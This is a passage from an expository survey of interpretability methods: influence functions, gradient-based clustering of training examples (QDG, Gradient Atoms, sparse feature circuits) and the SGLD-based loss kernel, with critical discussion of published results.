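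Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained parameters. Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. Because training had not converged, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. The other two are ordinary errors that arise because the formula is linear and software solves it only approximately. In most networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the other three.

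Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data. For the usual classification loss, it is equivalent to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The second term raises the loss on one example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their starting point. Minimising all three together approximates how the trained network would forget that example while changing as little else as possible. θˢ already minimises the first and third terms, so it does not matter whether the original training had converged.

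They trained five kinds of network on handwritten digits, removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss under each definition. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
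| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty examples per network is a small sample, and agreement on the ranking was sometimes weaker. For LeNet, the rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52. Overall, though, these influence estimates clearly predict the trained network's local response fairly well but are almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch.

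High correlations show that the calculation is accurate but not that the target is useful, so a critic could object that Bae and colleagues chose the target to fit the method. They reply that it serves many of the original purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. The local response may even be the better target for someone asking how an existing network treats two examples, since retraining from scratch produces a different network. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores this way, as how the trained model's grammatical preferences would change if a sentence were given more weight.

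*Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact influence for the proximal Bregman response, so it should not be treated as an approximation to the original quantity. The choice of λ is then part of the definition. As λ grows, the curvature matters less and the score approaches g′·g/λ, which ranks examples in the same order as the plain dot product.

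This complicates an early result that favoured skipping the correction. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, applied the inverse Hessian to the gradients of 1,000 digit images and found that it barely changed their direction and shortened them by a factor of 99 to 107. They concluded that gradient similarity could be used in place of influence. Heavy damping would also produce a nearly constant factor, so the result may not mean that the curvature itself is uniform.

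### Random seeds and rescaled weights

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end at different parameters, so they give different gradients and possibly different neighbours. The problem is worst for scores meant to predict the effect of removing a single example, because that effect is tiny and, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining. Yeh and colleagues therefore remove groups of examples and average over several retraining runs. Dai and colleagues train five reference models and compute the scores separately for each. A grouping that appears in only one of several runs may still describe that network correctly, but it is weak evidence about the data or the architecture.

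If a training set contains two nearly identical copies of a text, removing one changes almost nothing, so scores based on removal are low for both, even though together they may explain an answer. TracIn instead credits each copy for the training steps that used it, which Garima and colleagues count as an advantage.

Rescaling the weights can also change the scores without changing a single prediction. Consider one parameter with a gradient of 1 on both examples and a curvature of 1. A rescaling that makes its gradients ten times larger also makes its curvature 100 times larger, and the opposite rescaling does the reverse. The parameter's contribution to each score is as follows:

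| Score | Gradients ten times smaller | Original | Gradients ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Inverse curvature, no damping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse curvature, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The exact correction removes the effect of rescaling, but damping brings part of it back. TrackStar also removes the effect by dividing both gradients by their typical sizes, as long as those sizes are computed from the rescaled network. LESS adjusts only the training gradient, so some of the effect remains. Using the cosine of the two gradients does not remove it.

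### What the calculations cost

Recent papers report very different costs, partly because some methods can reuse their results.

| Method | Model and data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | Llama-2-7B with adapters, about 270,000 examples, four checkpoints | 48 hours on one A100 processor, 17.7 GB of storage |
| TrackStar | 8 billion parameters, 365 million passages | 87 TB of storage |
| EK-FAC | OLMo2-1B, 100,000 documents, one prompt | about one hour on 16 V100 processors |

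The EK-FAC figure comes from *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026), which used only 100 prompts because the calculations for all six of its models took about 18 days. LESS and TrackStar compute each training gradient once, store it in compressed form, and compare it with any number of later queries. The gradient calculations for LESS take 48 hours, not counting the warm-up run, but selecting data for a new task then takes under a minute.

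Those figures are for comparing training examples with a small number of queries. Grouping the examples means comparing them with one another, and 270,000 examples form about 36 billion pairs.

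## Grouping examples by their gradients

Ten thousand examples form about 50 million pairs, too many for anyone to inspect. Clustering sorts the examples into a few hundred groups that a person can read. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues clustered examples by their loss gradients, and they stated their assumption that gradient similarity can stand in for mechanistic similarity.

Michaud and colleagues argue that examples that rely on the same module have overlapping gradients. Clustering relies on the reverse inference, that examples with similar gradients share a module. As with loss curves, this inference fails whenever something else causes the similarity. They call gradient similarity a crude proxy.

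### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), takes its name from the quanta that they think networks learn. It first scales each example's gradient to length 1, so that the dot product of two gradients is their cosine c. It then converts each cosine to an angular similarity,

s = 1 − arccos(c)/π

which runs from 0 for opposite gradients to 1 for parallel ones. A cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.80, a cosine of 0.2 becomes 0.56, and perpendicular gradients get 0.5. The conversion keeps the pairs in the same order and removes the negative numbers, which the next step can't handle.

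That step is spectral clustering, which treats the examples as a network where the strength of the link between two examples is their similarity, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It computes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of link strengths, uses them to give each example a short list of coordinates, and runs k-means on the coordinates. If two groups had no links between them, all members of a group would get the same coordinates and k-means would separate the groups easily. Real gradients are much harder to separate because each example has many links outside its cluster, and those links are not close to zero. In a set of 10,000, an example in a cluster of 25 has 24 links inside the cluster and 9,975 outside it, and even a link to an unrelated example has a strength of about 0.5.

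Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above about 0.905 for the correct token. They set this limit because a model may have no mechanism for a prediction it fails at, and because they expected tokens with very low loss to be more likely to depend on a single skill. A drawback of the limit is that normalised gradients can mislead when predictions are this confident.

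They also left out many tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text, because such tokens are very common and QDG had trouble grouping them in early experiments. They excluded the gradients of the normalisation layers and the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, since the conversion layers may reveal more about the input and output than about the computation between them. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one A100 processor.

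### What the clusters contained

With 400 clusters, many but not all showed some coherent behaviour. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers. The researchers also tried QDG on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. One of its clusters consisted almost entirely of the word "time" after "Once upon a". Others contained opening quotation marks, nouns that had already appeared in the story, and commas after phrases such as "All of a sudden".

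In most of the clusters from the Pythia model, the examples involved predicting the same token. Michaud and colleagues report that there was usually a coherent reason the examples shared that token, but they judged this by reading the clusters manually.

Some of this grouping follows from the loss itself. The output error p − e is negative at the correct token and positive at the others, and its entries sum to zero. The errors of two examples therefore have a cosine of at least 0.5 if the examples share a correct token and at most 0.5 if they don't, whatever the model has computed. Excluding the output layer's gradients does not remove this effect, because the errors in every earlier layer are backpropagated from the output error.

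A cluster in which every answer is "the" is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The number-sequence cluster is better evidence because its answers vary. However, the model may represent different numbers with similar output vectors, which would also make their gradients similar.

Michaud and colleagues then checked whether the sizes of the clusters fitted their theory of why larger models have lower loss. The theory assumes that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and that models learn the most useful quanta first. Once a model has learned n of them, the loss that more quanta could remove is proportional to

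Σ k^−(α+1), summed over k > n, which is roughly n^−α / α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so this part of the loss falls as model size to the power −α. For the Pythia models, α was about 0.083. If each cluster corresponds to one quantum, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should therefore have a slope of about −1.08, but the measured slope was −1.24.

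The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count the gap between −1.24 and −1.08 as rough agreement. A test with known groups suggests that the uncertainty is larger. They ran QDG on a network trained on their artificial parity task, whose 500 subtasks had frequencies with a slope of −1.4. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes gave a slope of about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is nearly twice the gap they count as rough agreement.

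The slope may also have a simpler explanation. Word frequencies in English follow a similar law, with a slope of about −1. If most clusters correspond to single tokens, their sizes may reflect how common those tokens are.

Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as "neither very principled nor scalable". They add that the clusters provide examples of skills to study further but do not show how the model carries them out.

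### From clusters to circuits

One way to follow up a cluster is to look for the circuit behind it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated this for thousands of clusters, using the same small model, usually called Pythia-70M after its total parameter count.

They clustered tokens by their activations, their gradients, or the estimated effects of internal components on the prediction. For parameter gradients, they increased the number of tokens to 100,000, which would form about 5 billion pairs. This was too many for spectral clustering, so they projected each gradient to 30,000 numbers and ran k-means directly on the projected gradients.

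Their circuits consist of features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. For each cluster, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the loss on the correct token. The simplest estimate multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature by the change in the feature. This can be inaccurate in early layers, so they averaged the derivative over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. They then kept the features and connections with large effects.

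The circuits showed that some clusters that looked like a single behaviour contained more than one mechanism. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb. One set of features detected words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another detected grammatical objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". The two sets had largely separate effects on the output. In a cluster of number sequences, the model combined general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that detected a repeated pattern around a particular number, such as 3.

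The procedure produces a circuit even for a mixed cluster because it averages effects over examples. Suppose half the examples depend on one feature with an effect of 1, and the other half depend on another feature with the same effect. Each feature then has an average effect of 0.5, and both may enter the circuit even though no example uses both. Finding a circuit for a cluster doesn't show that its examples share a mechanism. That requires comparing the effects example by example, which Rai and colleagues do when they form the clusters, using the contribution of each connection.

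Marks and colleagues say that evaluating the clusters and circuits remains an important open problem. They tried several signals, so their examples do not show how gradient clusters compare with activation clusters.

### Gradient Atoms

QDG puts each example in exactly one cluster. This is a problem for polygenic tokens, which need several skills. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) instead describes each gradient as a combination of a few directions, called atoms. Suppose three examples have the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third example uses both, with a coefficient of 0.71 for each.

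Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a language model from Google, on 5,000 instructions with responses. They covered tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction, coding and creative writing. The fine-tuning changed only low-rank adapters in the attention layers, with 2.2 million parameters in 136 matrices. The method then has five steps:

1. Compute the loss gradient of each example with respect to the adapters.
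2. For each matrix, keep the gradient's components along 50 directions found by EK-FAC, and divide each by the square root of the curvature in that direction. This leaves 6,800 numbers per example.
3. Scale each result to length 1, and learn 500 atoms that can reconstruct all the gradients, with a penalty for using many atoms at once.
4. Score each atom's coherence, which is the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.
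5. Convert chosen atoms back into changes to the adapters, to see what they do to the model.

The second step stops high-curvature directions from dominating the atoms. It also connects the method to influence functions, since the dot product of two gradients rescaled this way is the influence formula g′ᵀH⁻¹g, limited to the directions kept. One drawback is that the method keeps only the leading directions of each matrix, so it discards the low-curvature directions, which influence functions weight most heavily.

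The strength of the penalty greatly affects how many examples each atom is active on. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom was active on about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples and mixed unrelated patterns. With a penalty of 1, no atom was active on any example. Rosser used 0.1, which gave about 100 examples per atom, or roughly ten atoms per example.

Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. Rosser regards most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures. These were the five most coherent:

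| What the top examples had in common | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions with one-word or numerical answers | 0.725 |
| Correcting grammar and editing sentences | 0.672 |
| Yes/No or True/False questions | 0.647 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 |
| Assigning one of several labels | 0.614 |

Rosser concludes that the atoms capture types of task rather than topics, and that gradients reflect shared computational strategies. But several of the descriptions are of the answer's format, such as one word, Yes or No, or a label from a list, rather than how the model finds the answer. Two less coherent atoms correspond to bulleted and numbered lists. A model could use quite different knowledge to answer two True/False questions and still get similar gradients, because in both cases it is learning to begin with "True" or "False". Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that vary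 the question and the answer format separately.

The coherence score may also favour such atoms. A long answer's gradient sums contributions from many different words, while a short answer's gradient comes from only a few tokens, which are often the same across examples. The score also uses the original gradients, which high-curvature directions tend to dominate. The average cosine of 20 randomly chosen examples with answers of similar length would be a useful comparison.

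### Steering with the atoms

Rosser tested five atoms by adding each one to the adapters' weights and subtracting it, at five strengths in each direction. For each atom, the steered model answered 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour being measured. A simple text search counted how often the behaviour appeared. The table gives the most extreme results across the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering | Highest | Lowest |
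|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this atom has something to do with making lists, because a change that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce such an increase. The other increases are much less convincing, because the margin of error on a single percentage is about ten points with 100 questions, and the best of ten settings will tend to look good by luck.

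Suppressing a behaviour is weaker evidence still, because almost any change that harms the model enough would suppress it. The model became incoherent at the highest strengths of the Yes/No atom. When the atom for missing input reduced that behaviour to zero, the model replied "Okay." to incomplete requests. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the suppression is specific to the atoms.

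Coherence did not predict how well an atom worked for steering. The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five but by far the largest effect, so keeping only the most coherent atoms would have excluded it. Rosser suggests that the effect also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour.

### Recovering known groups

Some datasets have labels that the clustering method never sees, which makes it possible to check the groups afterwards. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, used solutions to maths problems written by two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed gradients of the solutions' log-probabilities in a third model, Qwen2.5-Base 1.5B, projected them to fewer dimensions and clustered them. The clusters recovered which model had written each solution with an F1 score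 of 98.7%. (F1 combines the share of a cluster that belongs there with the share of the true group that the cluster contains.)

The result shows that gradients contain plenty of information about a text's author, and that clustering can find it without labels. It does not show that the clusters separate methods of reasoning. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote a text, using 10,000 texts from each model, and tested them on new texts. Accuracy reached about 99% for many combinations of models. If a text's style is enough to identify its author, the gradient clusters may also reflect wording and layout.

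A model given several attempts at a problem often repeats the same approach. Wu and colleagues used the clusters to make the attempts more varied. They trained the model to associate each group of solutions with its own label, then divided the attempts evenly between the labels. Grouping solutions by gradient clustering worked almost as well as grouping them by their true authors. On a general set of maths problems with no known groups, clustering improved the chance of at least one correct attempt by up to 10% over ordinary training.

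That second result needs a control, because some of the improvement on the maths problems could come from dividing the data into groups, whatever the groups contain. In one of their earlier experiments, on a number puzzle, even dividing the training data at random sometimes helped, though it did no better than dividing it by the search method each solution used.

Gradients can also recover groups because the model makes different errors on them. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) explains this with logistic regression, a classifier with one layer and two classes, whose weight gradient is the output error times the input. Suppose a dataset has 90 common examples with an error of 0.1 and 10 rare ones with an error of 0.9. The common group counts nine times as much as the rare one in the average input, but both count equally in the average gradient because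 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. Subtracting the average gradient from each example's gradient then makes the groups easier to separate by cosine similarity.

This helps find rare examples that a model handles badly. But the separation comes partly from the size and sign of the errors, and the classifier applies the same weights to both groups.

### When embeddings and gradients disagree

A common alternative is to cluster examples by their text embeddings. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) took 500 pairs of sentences from a standard benchmark and computed two cosine similarities for each pair, one between the embeddings and one between the gradients of adapters in Llama-2-7B. The two similarities correlated poorly, and they conclude that similar inputs do not necessarily have similar effects on learning.

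The disagreement alone does not show which measure is right, since random numbers would also correlate poorly with embedding similarity. Two sentences with the same meaning might have different gradients because the model processes them differently, or because one contains a rare word that dominates its gradient. Deciding between the measures requires other evidence, such as the effect of training on each set of groups.

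Sridharan and colleagues trained a separate adapter, or specialist, on each cluster, and used a small classifier called a router to choose a specialist for each new prompt. They tested this on a mixture of finance, stories, code and maths, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-2-7B.

| How they grouped the training data | Mixture | MATH |
|---|---|---|
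| No groups, one adapter | 48.1% | 28.4% |
| Random groups | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| Clusters of embeddings | 53.3% | 32.9% |
| Clusters of gradients | 59.1% | 46.8% |

Random groups did worse than a single adapter, so the content of the groups matters here. Gradient clusters also did clearly better than embedding clusters. Some of this advantage may come from the starting point, since the gradient method started each specialist from an adapter already trained on 5% of the data, and it is unclear whether the embedding method did too. The results are still reasonable evidence that gradients are better than embeddings for dividing up training data. They are weaker evidence that the network processes the examples in a group in the same way, because examples can be useful to train on together even if the network processes them differently.

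The router's results complicate the claim that text similarity misses what gradients capture. Using only the text of a prompt, the router chose the right specialist 99.4% of the time, though it is just a fixed text encoder with one trained layer on top. Even choosing the specialist whose examples had the closest average embedding was right 95.1% of the time. The gradient clusters must therefore correspond to something easy to detect in the text.

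The most distinctive words in each cluster support the same conclusion. The mixture came from four sources, and four of the seven clusters closely resemble them. One has "stock", "market" and "tax", another has "little", "girl" and "mom", and the other two contain Python keywords and mathematical symbols. The remaining three are more mixed. One of them, for example, has "function", "return" and "price". Embeddings may be good enough to tell finance from children's stories but poor at predicting which of two similar sentences has the more similar gradient.

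### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means and spectral clustering return as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the data contain no groups. A common way to choose the number is the silhouette score. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all examples. An example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. One that is closer to a neighbouring cluster than to its own has a negative score.

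Sridharan and colleagues first reduced the gradients to the directions that explain most of their variation, then chose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score. On MATH, both the score and the accuracy of the specialists rose up to five clusters, then levelled off or fell slightly. Someone looking for specific skills would probably need far more than five. Michaud and colleagues had no principled way to choose the number of clusters, so they tried many and measured the slope across all of them. For spectral clustering, Marks and colleagues chose the number that produced the most clusters containing examples from more than one passage of text.

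The silhouette score measures how well clusters separate under a given measure of similarity, but it doesn't show whether that measure is useful. For example, gradients that separate cleanly by answer length would score well. A better way to compare measures is to train a model on the examples each one selects, as *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) does. The researchers clustered text embeddings of 50,000 reasoning examples, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. They then trained a language model on each cluster and compared the results with training on random examples and on examples chosen using the model's activations. Only the selections based on activations were useful. The study did not test gradients, but the same comparison would work for them.

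Repeating the clustering with several numbers of clusters and several random seeds shows how often each pair of examples ends up together. Pairs that stay together across most runs are better candidates for further study than pairs grouped together only under one setting. Running the same procedure on random vectors with the same covariance as the gradients gives a useful baseline. If the real gradients have no higher silhouette score than the random vectors, the boundaries between clusters are probably arbitrary.

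### Reading the clusters

People are good at finding something in common among a handful of texts. Suppose a researcher reads five examples from each of 400 clusters, and the description "formal writing" fits 30% of the dataset. If the examples were grouped at random, the chance that the description fits all five from a given cluster would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so we would expect about one such cluster among the 400. With 50 equally common descriptions, we would expect about 50 chance matches.

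A simple safeguard is to write the description after reading half of the cluster, then have someone else check whether it fits the other half better than it fits examples from other clusters. That person should not know which cluster each example comes from. The examples to check should also come from the whole cluster. Rosser described each atom from the 20 examples where it was most active, but the typical atom was active on about 100, and the rest may have less in common.

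Before interpreting a cluster as a skill, the researcher should check how well simpler properties explain it. These include the correct token, the answer format, the length of the text and the dataset it came from. If sorting the examples by their correct token gives almost the same groups, the gradients have added little information.

The researcher can then cluster only examples with the same correct token, so that differences in the correct token can't explain the groups. For example, if the correct token is "to", a useful clustering would separate "They were excited to" from "They asked us to", two cases for which Marks and colleagues found different features.

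## Perturbing the weights to see which losses move together

A gradient describes how the loss responds to an infinitesimal change in the weights. Researchers can instead make many small but finite changes to the weights and record the loss on every example after each one. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, the network depends on some of the same weights, or combinations of weights, for both.

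Take the idealised digit classifier in which one hidden unit recognises sevens with a crossbar and another recognises plain sevens. Suppose we perturb its weights four times and get these losses:

| What the perturbation damages | Crossed seven A | Crossed seven B | Plain seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The crossed-seven unit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The plain-seven unit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
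| Both units | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The losses on the two crossed sevens have a correlation of 1, and the loss on the plain seven has a correlation of 0 with both. We could therefore group the images correctly without knowing that the two units exist.

### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues define the loss kernel as the covariance of two examples' losses,

K(x, x′) = Cov[ℓ(x; θ), ℓ(x′; θ)]

where θ is drawn at random from the distribution

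p(θ) ∝ exp(−βL(θ)) × exp(−(γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

Here L is the average training loss and θ* is the trained network's parameters. The papers write this β as nβ. The first factor favours weights with low training loss. With β = 20, raising the average loss by 0.1 makes a setting of the weights about seven times less likely. The second factor is a Gaussian that keeps the samples close to the trained network. With γ = 4,000, the Gaussian alone would let each weight vary by about 0.016.

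The low-loss factor matters because large random changes would break the network, and the losses of a broken network reveal little about how the trained one works. Dividing K by the standard deviations of the two losses gives their correlation, R. Most of the analyses use R so that examples with highly variable losses don't dominate.

Nobody can draw directly from this distribution in millions of dimensions. Adam and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from θ*, each step changes the weights by

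Δθ = −(η/2)[β∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η ξ

The gradient, estimated from a small random batch of training data, pushes the weights towards lower loss. The second term pulls them back towards θ*, and ξ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. After some initial steps, the researchers record the loss on every example of interest at each step. They run several chains in parallel and compute the covariances from all the recorded losses.

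Discarding the initial steps is important because most losses rise as the weights first drift away from θ*, and this shared rise would make unrelated examples look correlated.

### From covariances to gradients

For small perturbations, the loss kernel reduces to gradient similarity. Suppose we drop the low-loss factor and add independent noise δ with variance σ² to every weight. To first order, the loss on x changes by g·δ and the loss on x′ by g′·δ. The covariance of these changes is

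Cov(g·δ, g′·δ) = gᵀ E[δδᵀ] g′ = σ² g·g′

because E[δδᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix. The correlation is the cosine of the two gradients.

Each change g·δ is a random weighted sum of the gradient's entries, just as in a random projection. Recording the losses under 8,000 independent perturbations therefore amounts to projecting each gradient to 8,000 numbers, with a similar error of about 0.011 in each correlation. Successive SGLD steps are not independent, so their error is larger.

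Restoring the low-loss factor brings in the curvature. At a minimum, L(θ) is approximately its minimum value plus ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The exponent of the sampling distribution becomes −½δᵀ(βH + γI)δ, so δ is Gaussian with covariance (βH + γI)⁻¹. To first order,

K(x, x′) ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′ = (1/β) gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g′, with λ = γ/β

This is the damped influence function. If β equals the number of training examples, it estimates how much removing x from the training data would raise the loss on x′. Influence functions usually measure the effect of giving x more weight, so they have the opposite sign.

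The choice of γ can change the sign of the correlation. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradients are g = (1, 1) and g′ = (1, −0.5), and β = 1. The formula gives a correlation of −0.92 when γ is 1 and 0.28 when γ is 1,000. As γ grows further, the correlation approaches the cosine similarity of the gradients, 0.32.

The loss kernel also includes effects that these formulas leave out. Suppose the losses on two images are ½δ² and 2δ², where δ is the change in one shared weight. Both gradients are zero at δ = 0, so gradient similarity cannot show that the images are related. But the second loss is always four times the first, so the two losses have a correlation of 1 when the weight is varied. This matters for well-trained networks because their gradients are tiny on most examples.

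### Why neural networks break the approximation

The quadratic approximation suits models that statisticians call regular. *Patterning* (2026) explains that in a regular model, different parameters always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how sensitive the distributions are to the parameters. With enough data, the sampling distribution of a regular model approaches a Gaussian. Other models, including neural networks, are singular. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies the shape of the low-loss region in singular models.

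That region can be curved. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and the predictions depend only on their product. If the trained network has a = b = 1, every positive pair with ab = 1 has the same loss, and these pairs form a curve. The quadratic approximation replaces the curve with the straight line a + b = 2. That line includes the point (2, 0), where the unit contributes nothing to the output. Samples drawn using the actual loss follow the curve.

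The Hessian can also miss how fast the loss rises farther away. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loss with a very small quadratic coefficient and a larger quartic one, such as 0.01w² + w⁴. If we tolerate a loss of 0.01, the quadratic term alone would let w reach 1, but the actual limit is about 0.31.

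Some researchers expect the low-loss region to contain much more information. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) proposes that the region's geometry encodes the internal structure of the computation in Turing machines and potentially in neural networks, where this is still a hypothesis. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues say that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks rarely reach.

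The practical version of the loss kernel also lacks some of the theory's advantages. The Gaussian factor applies equally to all weights, so rescaling a hidden unit's weights can change the kernel without changing any prediction, as with damped influence functions. Adam and colleagues suggest that a version defined for infinite data might avoid this, but they have not constructed one.

### Addition and division

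If a network handles two tasks with separate weights, their losses should have zero covariance. Adam and colleagues prove this by splitting the parameters into θ_A and θ_B, where each task's loss depends on only one set. The total loss and the squared distance in the Gaussian are then each a sum of a θ_A term and a θ_B term. The sampling distribution is therefore a product of one distribution for θ_A and one for θ_B, which makes the two losses independent.

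Two losses can depend on the same weights and still have zero covariance. For example, if independent noise δ₁ and δ₂ of equal variance is added to two weights, and one loss changes by δ₁ + δ₂ while the other changes by δ₁ − δ₂, the covariance of the losses is zero.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 until it answered every training example correctly. They gave each operation its own set of tokens to encourage the model to learn separate mechanisms. They computed the loss kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between inputs from different tasks fell in a narrow range around zero, while those between inputs from the same task were substantially larger. A two-dimensional map based on the correlations showed one cluster for each task, plus a small one for divisions of zero, where the answer is always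 zero.

They also report that a single axis separates the tasks with an ROC-AUC of 0.931. Two inputs drawn at random, one from each task, fall in the expected order along that axis 93.1% of the time. The axis comes from how much each input's expected loss rose under perturbation, so the figure does not measure the kernel's accuracy.

The experiment shows that the kernel can recover two tasks, but nobody has established that the network solves them with separate mechanisms. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand this network well enough to say. The separate tokens are also a confound. Each token has its own input and output weights, and those alone could cause the kernel to separate the tasks. Training a network to do addition with both sets of tokens would show how large this effect is. The result doesn't show that the loss kernel is better than gradients, because two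 tasks with entirely separate weights also have gradients with a dot product of zero.

### A map of ImageNet

The second experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Adam and colleagues computed the correlations for 10,000 validation images, which took three hours on four A100 processors. An image's nearest neighbours often had a similar colour, texture, shape or layout. On a map of all the images, animals were largely separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, birds and insects each had their own region.

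The researchers compared these neighbours with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy (a terrier is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal). They took each image's 30 nearest neighbours, excluding images with the same label. The neighbours shared a WordNet category with the image more often than expected by chance, particularly at intermediate levels of the hierarchy.

They had to leave out images with the same label because noise in the final layer's weights can raise or lower the loss on all images of a class together, a problem that also affects gradients. After only ten SGLD steps on an untrained network, they could recover the labels perfectly.

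The match with WordNet is encouraging, but images of related animals also look alike, so any reasonable measure of visual similarity should match WordNet to some extent. Running the same test with activations or gradients would have shown how much the sampling adds, but Adam and colleagues did not do this.

The map also depends on the sampler's settings. Neighbours tended to share a colour when γ was low and the weights could move further, but a WordNet category when γ was high. Increasing γ beyond that changed the kernel little. These results suggest that different distances may reveal different levels of the network's organisation. However, the kernel should also most resemble ordinary gradient similarity when γ is high. The main experiment used a β of 20 and a γ of 4,000, so by the quadratic formula the low-loss factor restricts a direction more than the Gaussian does only if the loss's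 curvature in that direction exceeds 200.

### Examples with fragile predictions

The variance of an example's loss under perturbation, K(x, x), measures how fragile the network's prediction is. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images random labels and trained Inception-v1 until it converged. The average loss variance was 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and ranking images by variance separated the two groups with an ROC-AUC of 0.958. A network can classify ordinary images using features that many of them share, but it has to memorise wrong labels individually, which requires setting the weights more precisely.

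The mislabelled images also formed their own cluster on the map. *Interpreting Complexity*, an earlier essay on the same idea, reports a similar result for a small classifier trained on handwritten digits with 10% of the labels wrong. The essay recorded how each digit's loss changed over 1,000 SGLD steps and found that the mislabelled digits clustered together. It suggests that the network memorises different digits in similar ways.

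A simpler explanation is that predictions that depend on precise weight values all get worse as the weights drift, even if they depend on different weights. This is especially plausible for the digits, because the recordings began at the trained weights and so included the initial drift. Fragility is still a property of how the network handles an example, but two examples can be equally fragile without sharing a mechanism.

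Adam and colleagues also note that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and they recommend using it to choose examples for closer study.

### Bayesian influence functions

A covariance can also predict the effect of changing the training data. Suppose each training example i has a weight wᵢ, normally 1, and the sampling distribution is proportional to exp(−Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ)) times a fixed factor such as the Gaussian. Increasing wᵢ makes parameters with a high loss on example i less likely. For any quantity φ that depends on the parameters, differentiating its average gives

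∂E[φ]/∂wᵢ = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

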